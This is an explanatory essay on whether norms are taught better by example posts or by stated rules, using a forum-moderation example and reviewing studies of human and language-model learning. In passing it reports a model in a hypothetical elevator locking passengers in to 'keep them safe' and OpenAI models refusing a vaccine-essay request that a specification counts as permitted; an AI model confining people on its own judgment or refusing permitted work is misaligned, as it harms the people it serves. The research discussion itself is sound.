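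Ho and colleagues give a similar example, in which a teacher illustrates "even numbers" with either 2, 2 and 2 or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are equally likely to come up at random, but a learner who sees only 2s will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2". The forum's three adverts could mislead a learner in the same way if they all came from accounts less than a month old.

The other three posts are allowed, and each lacks exactly one of the features that matter. In one, a member recommends her electrician. In another, a member offers to hang a neighbour's door for free, and in the third, a member sells his old drill. These are contrast cases, allowed cases that closely resemble forbidden ones and so mark the boundary of a norm, like the points just outside the rectangle. Each shows that the feature it lacks is necessary for a post to be forbidden. A holiday photo is also allowed,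 but it lacks all three features, so it doesn't help a reader tell which of them matter.

Many rules also have separate parts. If the forum removes both paid adverts and requests for donations, no number of removed adverts will teach the ban on donation requests, because they fit a rule against adverts alone equally well. Each part needs at least one example of a removed post that no other part covers, and probably its own contrast cases. In the experiments by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, people likewise extended a rule to failures to act only after seeing an example of such a failure.

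So the theory predicts that examples will teach more if they include contrast cases, vary the features that don't matter and cover every branch of the rule. But it assumes that the labels are right, and contrast cases are often the hardest posts to judge. If a moderator in a hurry labels the tile cutter "removed", her example contradicts the rule she meant to teach. A mislabelled holiday photo would do less damage, since most readers would suspect a mistake.

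Real teachers also give their examples structure. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught text-matching patterns by showing strings that fit or didn't fit. The teachers' helpful examples came in clusters, which could make learning much easier. A learner that assumes each example was drawn independently ignores this structure.

### When nobody chose the examples to teach

A learner who assumes that a teacher chose the examples can draw the wrong conclusion if they came from somewhere else. Shafto and colleagues tested this with "widgets", drawings of lines of different lengths. They gave 28 students 27 widgets and asked them to choose three to teach someone about the range of lengths. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long.

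Another 84 people saw three widgets and rated how likely other drawings were to be widgets. Some saw a set that a teacher had chosen, and others saw a random set. Within each group, half heard the truth about where the set came from and half heard the opposite.

People generalized most narrowly when they saw a random set and believed that a teacher had chosen it. A random set usually contains medium lengths, but these people expected a teacher to show them the extremes, so they took the range to be narrower than it was. People who saw a teacher's set and thought it was random generalized most broadly. If the forum's moderators pinned their three most recent removals under the heading "What we don't allow", readers who assumed that the moderators had chosen those posts to mark the limits of the rule would read it too narrowly.

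Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to take a teacher's behaviour literally or to read lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who knows that grass is fine walks on it half the time when just getting around, but always when teaching, to show the robot that it is allowed.

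Suppose the person keeps to the pavement, and the robot began with no view either way. If the robot reads this literally, it should still give a probability of one third that grass is fine. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which would be wrong for anyone who just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

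1. a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching
2. a person who teaches and a literal robot
3. a person who doesn't teach and a literal robot
4. a person who doesn't teach and a robot that expects teaching

The proof ranks the first pair at least as high as the second, and the third at least as high as the fourth, because a robot that is right about the person does at least as well as one that is wrong. The second pair does at least as well as the third because Milli and Dragan define teaching as behaviour that helps a literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. The proof doesn't show how large the differences are, so they could be trivial for a particular task.

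Milli and Dragan reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It even did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant.

One reason is that people differ in how they teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because a robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too, and giving the robot a more accurate model of them didn't help.

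This evidence comes from one small game with eight possible answers, so it doesn't prove that a learner should always read examples literally. But it suggests that moderators should choose examples as a teacher would, without relying on the learner to work out why they chose them.

### Whether language models expect to be taught

Engineers can build software that assumes a user chose examples in order to teach it. Program synthesizers, which write a program or pattern from a user's examples, can work this way. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) describes a user who gives the string "01", which fits both a pattern of zeros followed by exactly one 1 and a pattern of zeros followed by any number of 1s, including none. A literal synthesizer treats the two patterns as equally likely. One that reasons about the user's choice prefers exactly one 1, because a user who meant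 the looser pattern might have shown a string with no 1s. According to *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), earlier work found that people needed fewer examples to convey their meaning to a synthesizer that reasons this way.

General-purpose language models aren't designed around these equations, so researchers have to test whether they treat examples as deliberately chosen. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler ability. They told five models that a computer program had produced certain numbers, such as 2, 16 and 4, and asked whether it would also produce others. People increasingly favour a narrow rule such as "powers of 2" as the examples accumulate, but the models mostly didn't. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people.

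The models did better when the prompt listed each number's properties. With that help, GPT-4o, the strongest of them, closely matched people's answers. It seems to have had the relevant information but not used it to compare rules until the prompt listed it. All five models are now well out of date, and newer ones may not need the help. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) also used the number game, mainly with OpenAI's o1-mini, and found that a Bayesian model predicted people's answers better than it predicted the language model's.

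Unlike those two studies, *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) involved a teacher, with language models in that role. The models saw the path that a learner had taken through a network and chose one link to reveal. Most models' choices were best described as those of an ideal Bayesian teacher, who infers what the learner doesn't know. A model that can choose examples well for others might also recognize when someone has chosen examples for it, but the experiment didn't test that.

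*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) comes closer. It tests whether a model revises a translation differently after a teacher deliberately corrects it than after she accidentally reveals her own version. But that concerns trust in a single answer, not what a set of cases implies about a rule. No study from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that gives a language model the same labelled examples of a rule and varies only whether they are presented as a teacher's choices or as random draws. The widget experiment would be easy to adapt for this.

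Without such a test, an operator can't tell which row of the forum table describes its model. If the moderators forbid only advertising and show the boiler post, their model might give the right rule a probability of 50% or 41%. The tile cutter example avoids this problem because its label refutes both wider rules, whatever the model assumes about why the example was chosen.

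## When does a stated rule teach better, and what does it leave open?

Choosing good examples takes work, which the moderators of the home repair forum could avoid by stating the rule in a sentence. Whether that sentence would teach a newcomer more than a few example posts depends on how complicated the rule is and whether she understands its words as the moderators do.

### Teaching by chat and by demonstration

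In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in an online game for pairs of strangers. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a character around the screen and collect shapes. The shapes came in eight kinds (blue or pink, square or triangular, solid or hollow), and each kind either won or lost a point. Only the other player, the teacher, could see which kinds won points. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each kind.

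The study's concepts had three levels of complexity, measured by how many features the shortest description has to mention. The simplest concepts needed one feature. For example, all blue shapes might be good. An intermediate concept, which one chat message described as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", needed four. The most complex concepts needed six.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who received messages learned more of the values than those who watched demonstrations. Both groups did worse as the concepts became more complex, but the demonstration group declined more.

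The intermediate concept shows why a rule can be hard to learn from demonstrations. Half of the pink shapes are good and half are bad, and the same is true of the blue, solid and hollow ones, so the learner has to notice a combination of features. Forums have rules like this too. Suppose members may promote their own firms only in the classifieds and recommend other people's firms only in the advice section. A newcomer who has seen three approved adverts in the classifieds may conclude that everything about businesses belongs there. Stating the rule in one sentence would keep her from posting her recommendation of an electrician in the wrong place.

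Her mistake is typical. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone whose teacher collects mostly triangles might decide that triangles are good and squares are bad. With the most complex concept, a rule like that can be right about six of the eight kinds, so a learner can score fairly well while missing every exception.

The statistical evidence for this simplification is weak (p = 0.045). All teachers had trouble with the most complex concept, and the difference between the methods appeared mainly at the intermediate level. Some teachers may also have simplified on purpose, because a rough rule earns points straight away.

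### Taking away the teacher's words

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did well because it let teachers name the features. They tested this in a second experiment, with 284 pairs, by hiding the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers could still see which objects were good, and the learners saw everything as before.

Chat teachers now had to point at particular objects, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". The layout changed every round, so these messages did little to help the learner in the next round. Learners with these teachers did much worse on the intermediate concept. They eventually grasped the simple one, but their lower scores along the way suggest that they learned it more slowly than learners who watched demonstrations. One teacher typed out the value of every object in every round, so language could in principle convey the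 information, though few people would go to that trouble.

Demonstrations worked about as well as before. In 75% of them, the teacher collected the most points possible, which doesn't require knowing what the learner sees. The learner had to work out what the good objects had in common. For the intermediate concept, teachers who gave demonstrations rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard.

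A moderator who can tell at once that a post must be removed, but can't say what is wrong with it, is in much the same position as the teachers who saw only the values. She can label posts reliably, but if she has to write a rule, she may only manage "nothing like last week's boiler thread", which won't help a newcomer who wants to post about tiles.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used an earlier version of the game, in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, and included some players who had no teacher. The table gives average final scores for 164 pairs and for the 55 players without a teacher, who saw only the learner's screen.

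| How the teacher taught | Could the teacher see colours and shapes? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | 100 |
| Chat | No | 59 |
| Demonstration | Yes | 98 |
| Demonstration | No | 105 |
| No teacher | – | 59 |

Messages from teachers who couldn't see the features helped learners no more, on average, than having no teacher. When teachers could see them, chat and demonstration led to almost the same score, but learners learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations learned that circles were generally good. Only those who received messages from a teacher with a full view gave enough weight to the best combination of colour and shape, such as pink circles. But many of these teachers named the best objects immediately and mentioned late, or never, that triangles were worthless. Someone who writes a rule can likewise leave out a part that seems too obvious to mention. Sumers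 and colleagues suggest demonstrating first and then correcting the learner in words, though they didn't test this.

People playing such a game already share a language, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from that. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) therefore trained small neural networks to teach one another which coloured shapes were valuable. Some teachers sent up to ten arbitrary symbols, whose meaning the networks had to learn during training. Others chose two examples to show.

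With only three colours and three shapes, students that learned from examples handled new situations better than those that learned from symbols. As the researchers added colours and shapes, the first group got worse and the second overtook it. Symbols also worked better when teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible situations. Students that learned from examples then did no better than chance, while those that learned from symbols stayed well above it. The symbol teacher used only two different messages in that case, so each must have conveyed something general.

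These networks are much simpler than people or chatbots, but their results suggest that a ready-made language isn't essential. By the end of training, though, teacher and student shared a code they had developed over 128,000 practice games. Across all three studies, stating a rule works when both sides share words for the features that decide the verdict, and those words help more as the rule gets more complicated.

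### Vehicles in the park

In these games it was always clear whether a shape was pink, but most words in real norms have doubtful cases. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers ordinary cars, but people can argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called this the "open texture" of language. A general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe where somebody has to decide. He thought no drafter could remove the fringe altogether, because nobody can foresee every case.

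The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but according to *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020), Fuller thought the rule clearly allowed the memorial. If the rule's purpose is to keep visitors safe, a truck on a pedestal doesn't conflict with it. In his view, people find an ordinary car an obvious violation only because they already have that purpose in mind.

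The plumber who signs with his firm's name raises Hart's kind of doubt. A closer match for the truck would be a member's joke advert for glass hammers he invented. He is clearly promoting his own product, but nobody is going to buy one.

Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, gives a general reason why text and purpose come apart. Rules usually forbid a type of action because it tends to cause some harm, and it doesn't always cause it. A household might ban shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. The ban stops a guest from trying on a brand-new pair, which would dirty nothing. Schauer calls this over-inclusion. It also allows a guest who has just walked barefoot through mud, which he calls under-inclusion. The household could ban dirty feet instead, but then every guest would have to judge her own. If the forum bans self-promotion in order to keep out sales pitches, the same four combinations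 arise:

| | Works as a sales pitch | Doesn't work as one |
|---|---|---|
| Wording forbids it | Advert for the poster's own tiling firm | Joke advert for glass hammers (over-inclusion) |
| Wording allows it | Friend praises the firm by secret arrangement (under-inclusion) | Question about grout |

An over-inclusive rule is worded too broadly, which can cause a model to over-generalize, or apply the norm behind the rule to cases the norm doesn't cover. For example, a model that applies "no self-promotion" literally will remove the joke advert. It has read the rule correctly but over-generalized the norm the moderators had in mind.

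Even so, Schauer defends following the text. It takes less time and effort than looking for the best outcome in each case, and people who look for the best outcome will often get it wrong. People can also learn from a clear text what they may do, even if they disagree about what is good. A forum's dozen moderators, for example, might not agree on whether the ban is meant to stop sales pitches or to protect members from fraud. If they all follow the wording, whether a post stays up depends less on who is on duty.

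### How people weigh text against purpose

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually use rules, a question Struchiner and colleagues tested. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking, to spare customers similar nuisances. The volunteers then judged whether various visitors had broken the rule.

| What the customer brought | Said the customer broke the rule |
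|---|---|
| Quiet dog that looked like a toy | 90% |
| Guide dog | 48% |
| Stuffed dead dog | 44% |
| Robot dog | 27% |
| Cat | 23% |
| Goldfish | 7% |

The volunteers thought the robot dog was much more likely to bother customers than the quiet dog, but far fewer of them said the robot dog broke the rule. In a second study, 200 people judged cases under four rules, including the bans on shoes and on vehicles. The estimated chance that they would call a case a violation was 62% when it broke only the rule's wording and 22% when it defeated only the rule's purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

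This seems to support Hart's view. The volunteers knew each rule's purpose from the stories, so the result also suggests that explaining a rule's purpose doesn't make people follow that purpose when it conflicts with the wording.

In the third study, however, 175 people judged borderline cases, such as a driver who causes a crash while dictating messages to his phone, under a law against texting while driving. Each person answered only one kind of question. Average judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the wording (0.55).

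The change might be due to the borderline cases, or to the questions, since people in the first two studies had rated wording and purpose alongside their verdict. A fourth study, with 364 people, therefore used clear cases again and varied the additional questions. When people weren't asked about blame, they were about as willing to see a violation in over-inclusion as in under-inclusion, with averages of 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When they also had to say whether the person was morally blameworthy, the averages were 4.58 for over-inclusion and 3.45 for under-inclusion. People apparently read a rule more literally when they can give their moral opinion separately.

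Moderators might therefore give a different verdict on the same post if their form includes the question "Is this harmful?" as well as "Does this break the rules?". This is a guess based on studies of mostly Brazilian volunteers who weren't moderating content. The third and fourth studies also used blame as a stand-in for purpose, and the two can differ. For example, an ambulance in the park endangers visitors, but few people would blame its driver.

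### Principles for AI models

Developers who train models on written principles have the same difficulty. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it by putting GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger tells the model that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asks for the lobby, the model locks them in to keep them safe. Later it lets them out because confining them longer might do more harm than good. Infection and confinement are both harms, and the laws don't rank them.

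For their main test, He and colleagues reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as rules. Five openly available models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened on over 85% of them. Part of the reason may be that many conversations have nothing to do with the rule. A model judging a soup recipe, for example, has to decide whether showing no desire to benefit humanity counts as a violation.

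The researchers also told the models to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. Where those instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one each model reached without any instruction. On average, all five models favored the broad reading to varying degrees, though some rules were read narrowly by most models. By contrast, the size principle implies that a learner who sees only violations should infer a narrow rule. An operator who switches from examples to a stated rule might therefore get a model that applies the rule too broadly instead of too narrowly. But a rule like "no self-promotion" may not invite broad readings as principles about humanity's benefit do.

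He et al. tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One was to give every judge the same approach to interpreting the rule, chosen from 12 that were adapted mostly from the maxims courts use to read statutes. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement, over 5,000 conversations. Judges given no approach disagreed the most, or close to it, on all five rules. Many of the approaches reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

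The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here a single model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each approach, and a second model revised the wording to bring the verdicts together. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of the 12 readings that reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one reading differs from the other 11, D is 0.41. The table shows the average D for five rules that had caused a lot of disagreement, over 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

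| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but some of them are probably due to the revised rules requiring less. The original rule on torture required a reply to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule only forbids a reply to "promote or condone" it. The soup recipe plainly passes the revised rule, but whether it passes the original is debatable. Seven people compared the old and new wordings of five rules that the researchers selected, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues accept that consistent verdicts may not be the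 ones the rule's writers wanted. For example, the forum's moderators could get almost perfect agreement by banning the word "discount", but most adverts would stay up.

A full specification also has principles that conflict with each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

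Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The researchers argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the specification itself is often the problem. Some of its principles conflict, such as assuming good intentions and withholding potentially dangerous information.

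The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as a problem, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. That sounds respectable, but judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

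Here it comes to (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. Because the curriculum contained nothing false, o3 judged that it complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The word "accurate" clearly excludes false statements but may or may not exclude omissions, a problem Hart would have recognized.

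Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Judges can also disagree because one has made a mistake, although the researchers checked and attributed most disputes to different readings of the principles. All the models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more often.

### Did examples reduce the disagreement?

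Neither study tested whether adding examples to written rules makes judges agree more often. Zhang et al. recommend adding examples where judges disagree, but they didn't add any and measure agreement again. He et al. changed the wording of the rules and the instructions for interpreting them. In one version of their method, a model saw three disputed conversations before rewriting a rule, but the finished rule didn't include the conversations or any verdicts on them. A direct test would give the same judges the Model Spec with and without its examples and compare how often they agree on new requests.

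The Model Spec already contained examples when the three judges reached a kappa of 0.42. So the examples hadn't removed the disagreement, though it might have been worse without them.

When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all five OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as violations of OpenAI's specification, which tells the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company, a request they consider directly analogous. But someone could reasonably reply that a business plan for a legal company needn't contain anything false, whereas the essay would have to mislead its readers. Both requests touch on public health, but the tobacco example doesn't show whether that similarity is the one that matters, just as Hart's second son can't tell which part of his father's gesture to copy. The two readings of the example give different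 answers about the vaccine essay, so OpenAI could show which one it intends by adding the essay to the specification with a verdict.

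## How do language models use rules and examples in a prompt?

An extra example, such as the vaccine essay with a verdict, helps only if the model draws the right lesson from it. Sometimes the model only has to recognize from the example a task it already knows. If a prompt lists "Japan: Tokyo", "Chile: Santiago" and "France: Paris" and then gives "Egypt", a model will answer "Cairo". It learned the capitals in training and needed the examples only to work out that it should name a capital rather than, say, a currency.

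Other examples have to teach the model something new. If the home repair forum allows adverts only in the classifieds and recommendations only in the advice section, a model can't learn this from training on text about forums in general. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this use of examples task learning, and calls the use of examples to identify a task the model has already learned task recognition.

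A model may have to learn a local norm from examples, rather than use them to recognize a rule it already knows. Three removed adverts will probably be enough for it to recognize a ban on spam, which most forums have. But if the forum counts a plumber's signature as self-promotion and most other forums don't, the model has to learn that from the forum's own moderation decisions.

### When the labels matter

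One way to tell the two uses apart is to give the model examples with wrong labels. If the examples only help the model identify a task it learned in training, wrong labels shouldn't lower its accuracy much.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that the set of possible answers, the kind of input and the format mattered more than whether each input had its correct label (as summarized in Gong and Wen, 2026, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*). A model that used the forum's examples in this way would behave much the same if the moderators mixed up the labels "removed" and "allowed".

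Two other early studies used ambiguous tasks. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) found that very large models trained with human feedback could match or beat people at working out which task was intended, but that neither size nor feedback was enough alone. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 models examples that fitted two rules at once. The models strongly preferred some rules, such as sorting texts by sentiment rather than punctuation. Instructions could shift these preferences, but the strongest ones, which came from earlier training, were hard to overcome.

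Later work shows that the labels in examples matter a lot when the model can't guess the task. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, on five tasks whose rules appeared only in the examples. In one, each image contained a blue number and a red number, and the model had to work out how the answer came from them. With four correct examples, the model got 66.6% of the answers right across the five tasks. With the answers shuffled among the examples, it got 35.7%, only slightly more than the 32.4% it got with no examples.

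So the early result probably reflects how models handle familiar tasks more than how they use examples in general. The order of examples can matter too. Gong and Wen cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which rearranging the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points.

### Do instructions and examples have the same effect inside a model?

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and the list of three capitals specify the same task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, examined whether the two prompts also produce the same internal state. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another.

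The researchers first recorded each head's average output while the model read good examples of a task. They then gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which say nothing useful about the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer:

score(a) = f(p̃ | a = ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f is the model's probability for the correct answer y, p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output and ā is its recorded average. If the model gave "Cairo" a probability of 5% before the replacement and 9% after, the head would score 0.04. The sum of the recorded averages of the 20 highest-scoring heads is called a "function vector". When the researchers add this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt containing only "Egypt", the model tends to name the capital.

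Earlier work made function vectors from examples. Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions, using about 50 simple tasks and small Llama and OLMo models. In the best models, function vectors made from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on questions that came with no instructions or examples.

The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions than for examples. The top 20 heads for each had 7 in common in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in common in those with 8 billion. This is still more overlap than chance would produce. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

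Adding the function vectors from both instructions and examples usually worked better than adding either one. This supports the common advice to combine instructions with examples, but less strongly than it seems to, because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding more to the model's activations rather than from combining different information. Function vectors are also only one way to look for a task inside a model, so instructions and examples could share a representation that this method misses.

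The result makes it risky to assume that a model that grasps a norm stated as a rule also grasps it when shown examples, or the reverse. Someone who found the attention heads that respond to the rule "no self-promotion" might learn little about how the model handles three removed posts given as examples.

### Better instructions or better examples?

Developers often use software to improve a prompt by testing many versions on cases with known answers. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* to compare instructions with examples. A second model rewrote the instructions over up to 32 trials. For the examples, the software tried up to 32 combinations of three cases that the model had already answered correctly, each shown with the model's working.

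The table gives average accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks, using the best method in each category.

| What the software improved | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the prompt had no examples) | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| Instructions only | 68.1% | 80.4% |
| Examples only | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Both | 77.3% | 85.0% |

The method in the last row used twice as many trials, but a combination also beat either method alone when Wan and colleagues kept the total at 32. Choosing the examples mattered more than having many of them. With the original instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.4% when the prompt included every case it had answered correctly, about three points less than with three selected cases.

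Some of the improved instructions contained examples. The second model wrote the instructions using cases the first model had gotten wrong, and it sometimes copied those cases into the new text. On a task about adjective order, one such prompt scored 84.5%. It scored 80.5% with only the copied cases and 71.0% with only the rest of the instruction.

Results from a newer optimizer seem to favour instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a prompt on a few cases, shows a model the results with written feedback, and has it write a better instruction. With Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA improved scores by more than twice as much as MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that optimizes both instructions and examples.

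GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in how they search for a prompt as well as in whether they select examples, so this doesn't show that examples have stopped helping. GEPA's instructions can also contain small examples. One prompt for writing search queries grew from a single line to several paragraphs of advice, including the suggestion to search for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covers only one parish.

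The value of examples may also depend on the task. Gong and Wen analysed 2,095 prompt revisions made by an optimizer. Revisions that added or improved examples were associated with accuracy gains about 3 points higher than other revisions on questions that need several facts, but about 4 points lower on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the study's 60 comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

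In all these studies, the software needed a set of correct answers to compare prompts. A forum could use its past decisions, but if its moderators disagreed about signatures, the software would choose whichever prompt best reproduced their inconsistent verdicts.

### The same rule as text and as video

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly comparing stating a rule with showing it. It has 160 tasks in which an AI agent must operate software or a simulated robot under an unusual rule, such as rewriting a notification in a particular letter case. The agent learns the rule from a text description or from a video of someone following it. Each task has three versions with different rules, so an agent that acts out of habit can get at most one version right. When three of the models were tested without being given the rule, none succeeded on more than about 8% of the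 software tasks.

On the 110 software tasks, the two strongest of the six models did about equally well with text and video. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 81.8% of tasks with each, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 75.5% with text and 77.3% with video. The other four models did better with text, by about 6 percentage points on average.

Text helped most when the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select or which label to give them. Its advantage was 4.5 to 9.6 points for these rules and zero for rules that are visible in the finished result, such as a format. Moderation norms are mostly hidden criteria, since the label "removed" doesn't show what was wrong with a post.

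Liu and colleagues also compared situations identical to the one in the video with new situations in the same application. The averages below come from 13 tasks.

| Models | Text, same situation | Text, new situation | Video, same situation | Video, new situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| The other four | 58% | 54% | 85% | 46% |

The weaker models looked much better with video as long as they could repeat what they had seen. An operator who tests a model on the same posts it was given as examples could be misled in the same way.

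Being able to identify the rule wasn't enough either. After watching the videos, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the software rules correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. Some of this gap comes from long workflows with many chances to make a mistake, so it would probably be smaller for a model that only has to label a post. Still, a moderator shouldn't assume that a model will apply a rule just because it can summarize the rule correctly.

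### When the instruction is vague

A demonstration can only add information that the instruction leaves out. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4 edit presentations in Google Slides. Of the 85 tasks, 43 had vague instructions, such as to make a slide look more professional, and 42 had precise ones. The model attempted each task three times and passed it if at least two attempts succeeded.

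On the vague tasks, the model passed 76.7% without a demonstration. With a plain numbered list of someone's clicks and keystrokes, it passed 86.0%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the same steps grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool", it passed 90.7%, significantly more than without a demonstration (p = 0.031).

These percentages correspond to 33, 37 and 39 tasks out of 43. With the plain list, the model completed six tasks it had failed without help, but failed two it had completed. The grouped steps also led to six more successes and caused no new failures. In one of the two tasks that failed with the plain list, making the title and subtitle consistent, the list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and the model confused them. The evidence that grouping works better than a plain list is weak because it rests on a difference of two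 tasks, with one model in one application.

On the precise tasks, the model's pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition, so demonstrations gave no overall benefit. This suggests that examples would add more to a rule like "be respectful" than to one like "no links to shops".

### Training with the rule stated

If a prompt contains both a rule and examples, a model may rely on the rule and learn less from the examples. Shabtay and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3-VL-8B. On two tasks, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 44.8% when they replaced an instruction that hinted at the task with a generic one. The model scored close to 100% when it first described the images in words, so it could read them well enough.

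The researchers then trained two copies of the model further on 23,578 problems, each with one to five example images and their answers. For one copy, the problems included only the examples. For the other, they also included the rule in words. The researchers then gave both copies new tests that didn't state the rule. The table gives their accuracy with four examples.

| Further training | Correct examples | Examples with shuffled answers |
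|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 35.7% |
| With the rule stated | 78.9% | 36.1% |
| With the rule hidden | 88.6% | 36.3% |

When the examples' answers were shuffled, all three versions did equally badly, so the training made a difference only when the examples were usable. The copy that had seen the rules learned less from examples than the copy that hadn't, but more than the untrained model did, even though it gave example images a smaller share of its attention in the middle and later layers.

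This experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that adding a rule to a prompt makes the model neglect the examples next to it. But it suggests that a developer who wants a model to learn from a community's past decisions should train it on some problems without giving it a rule.

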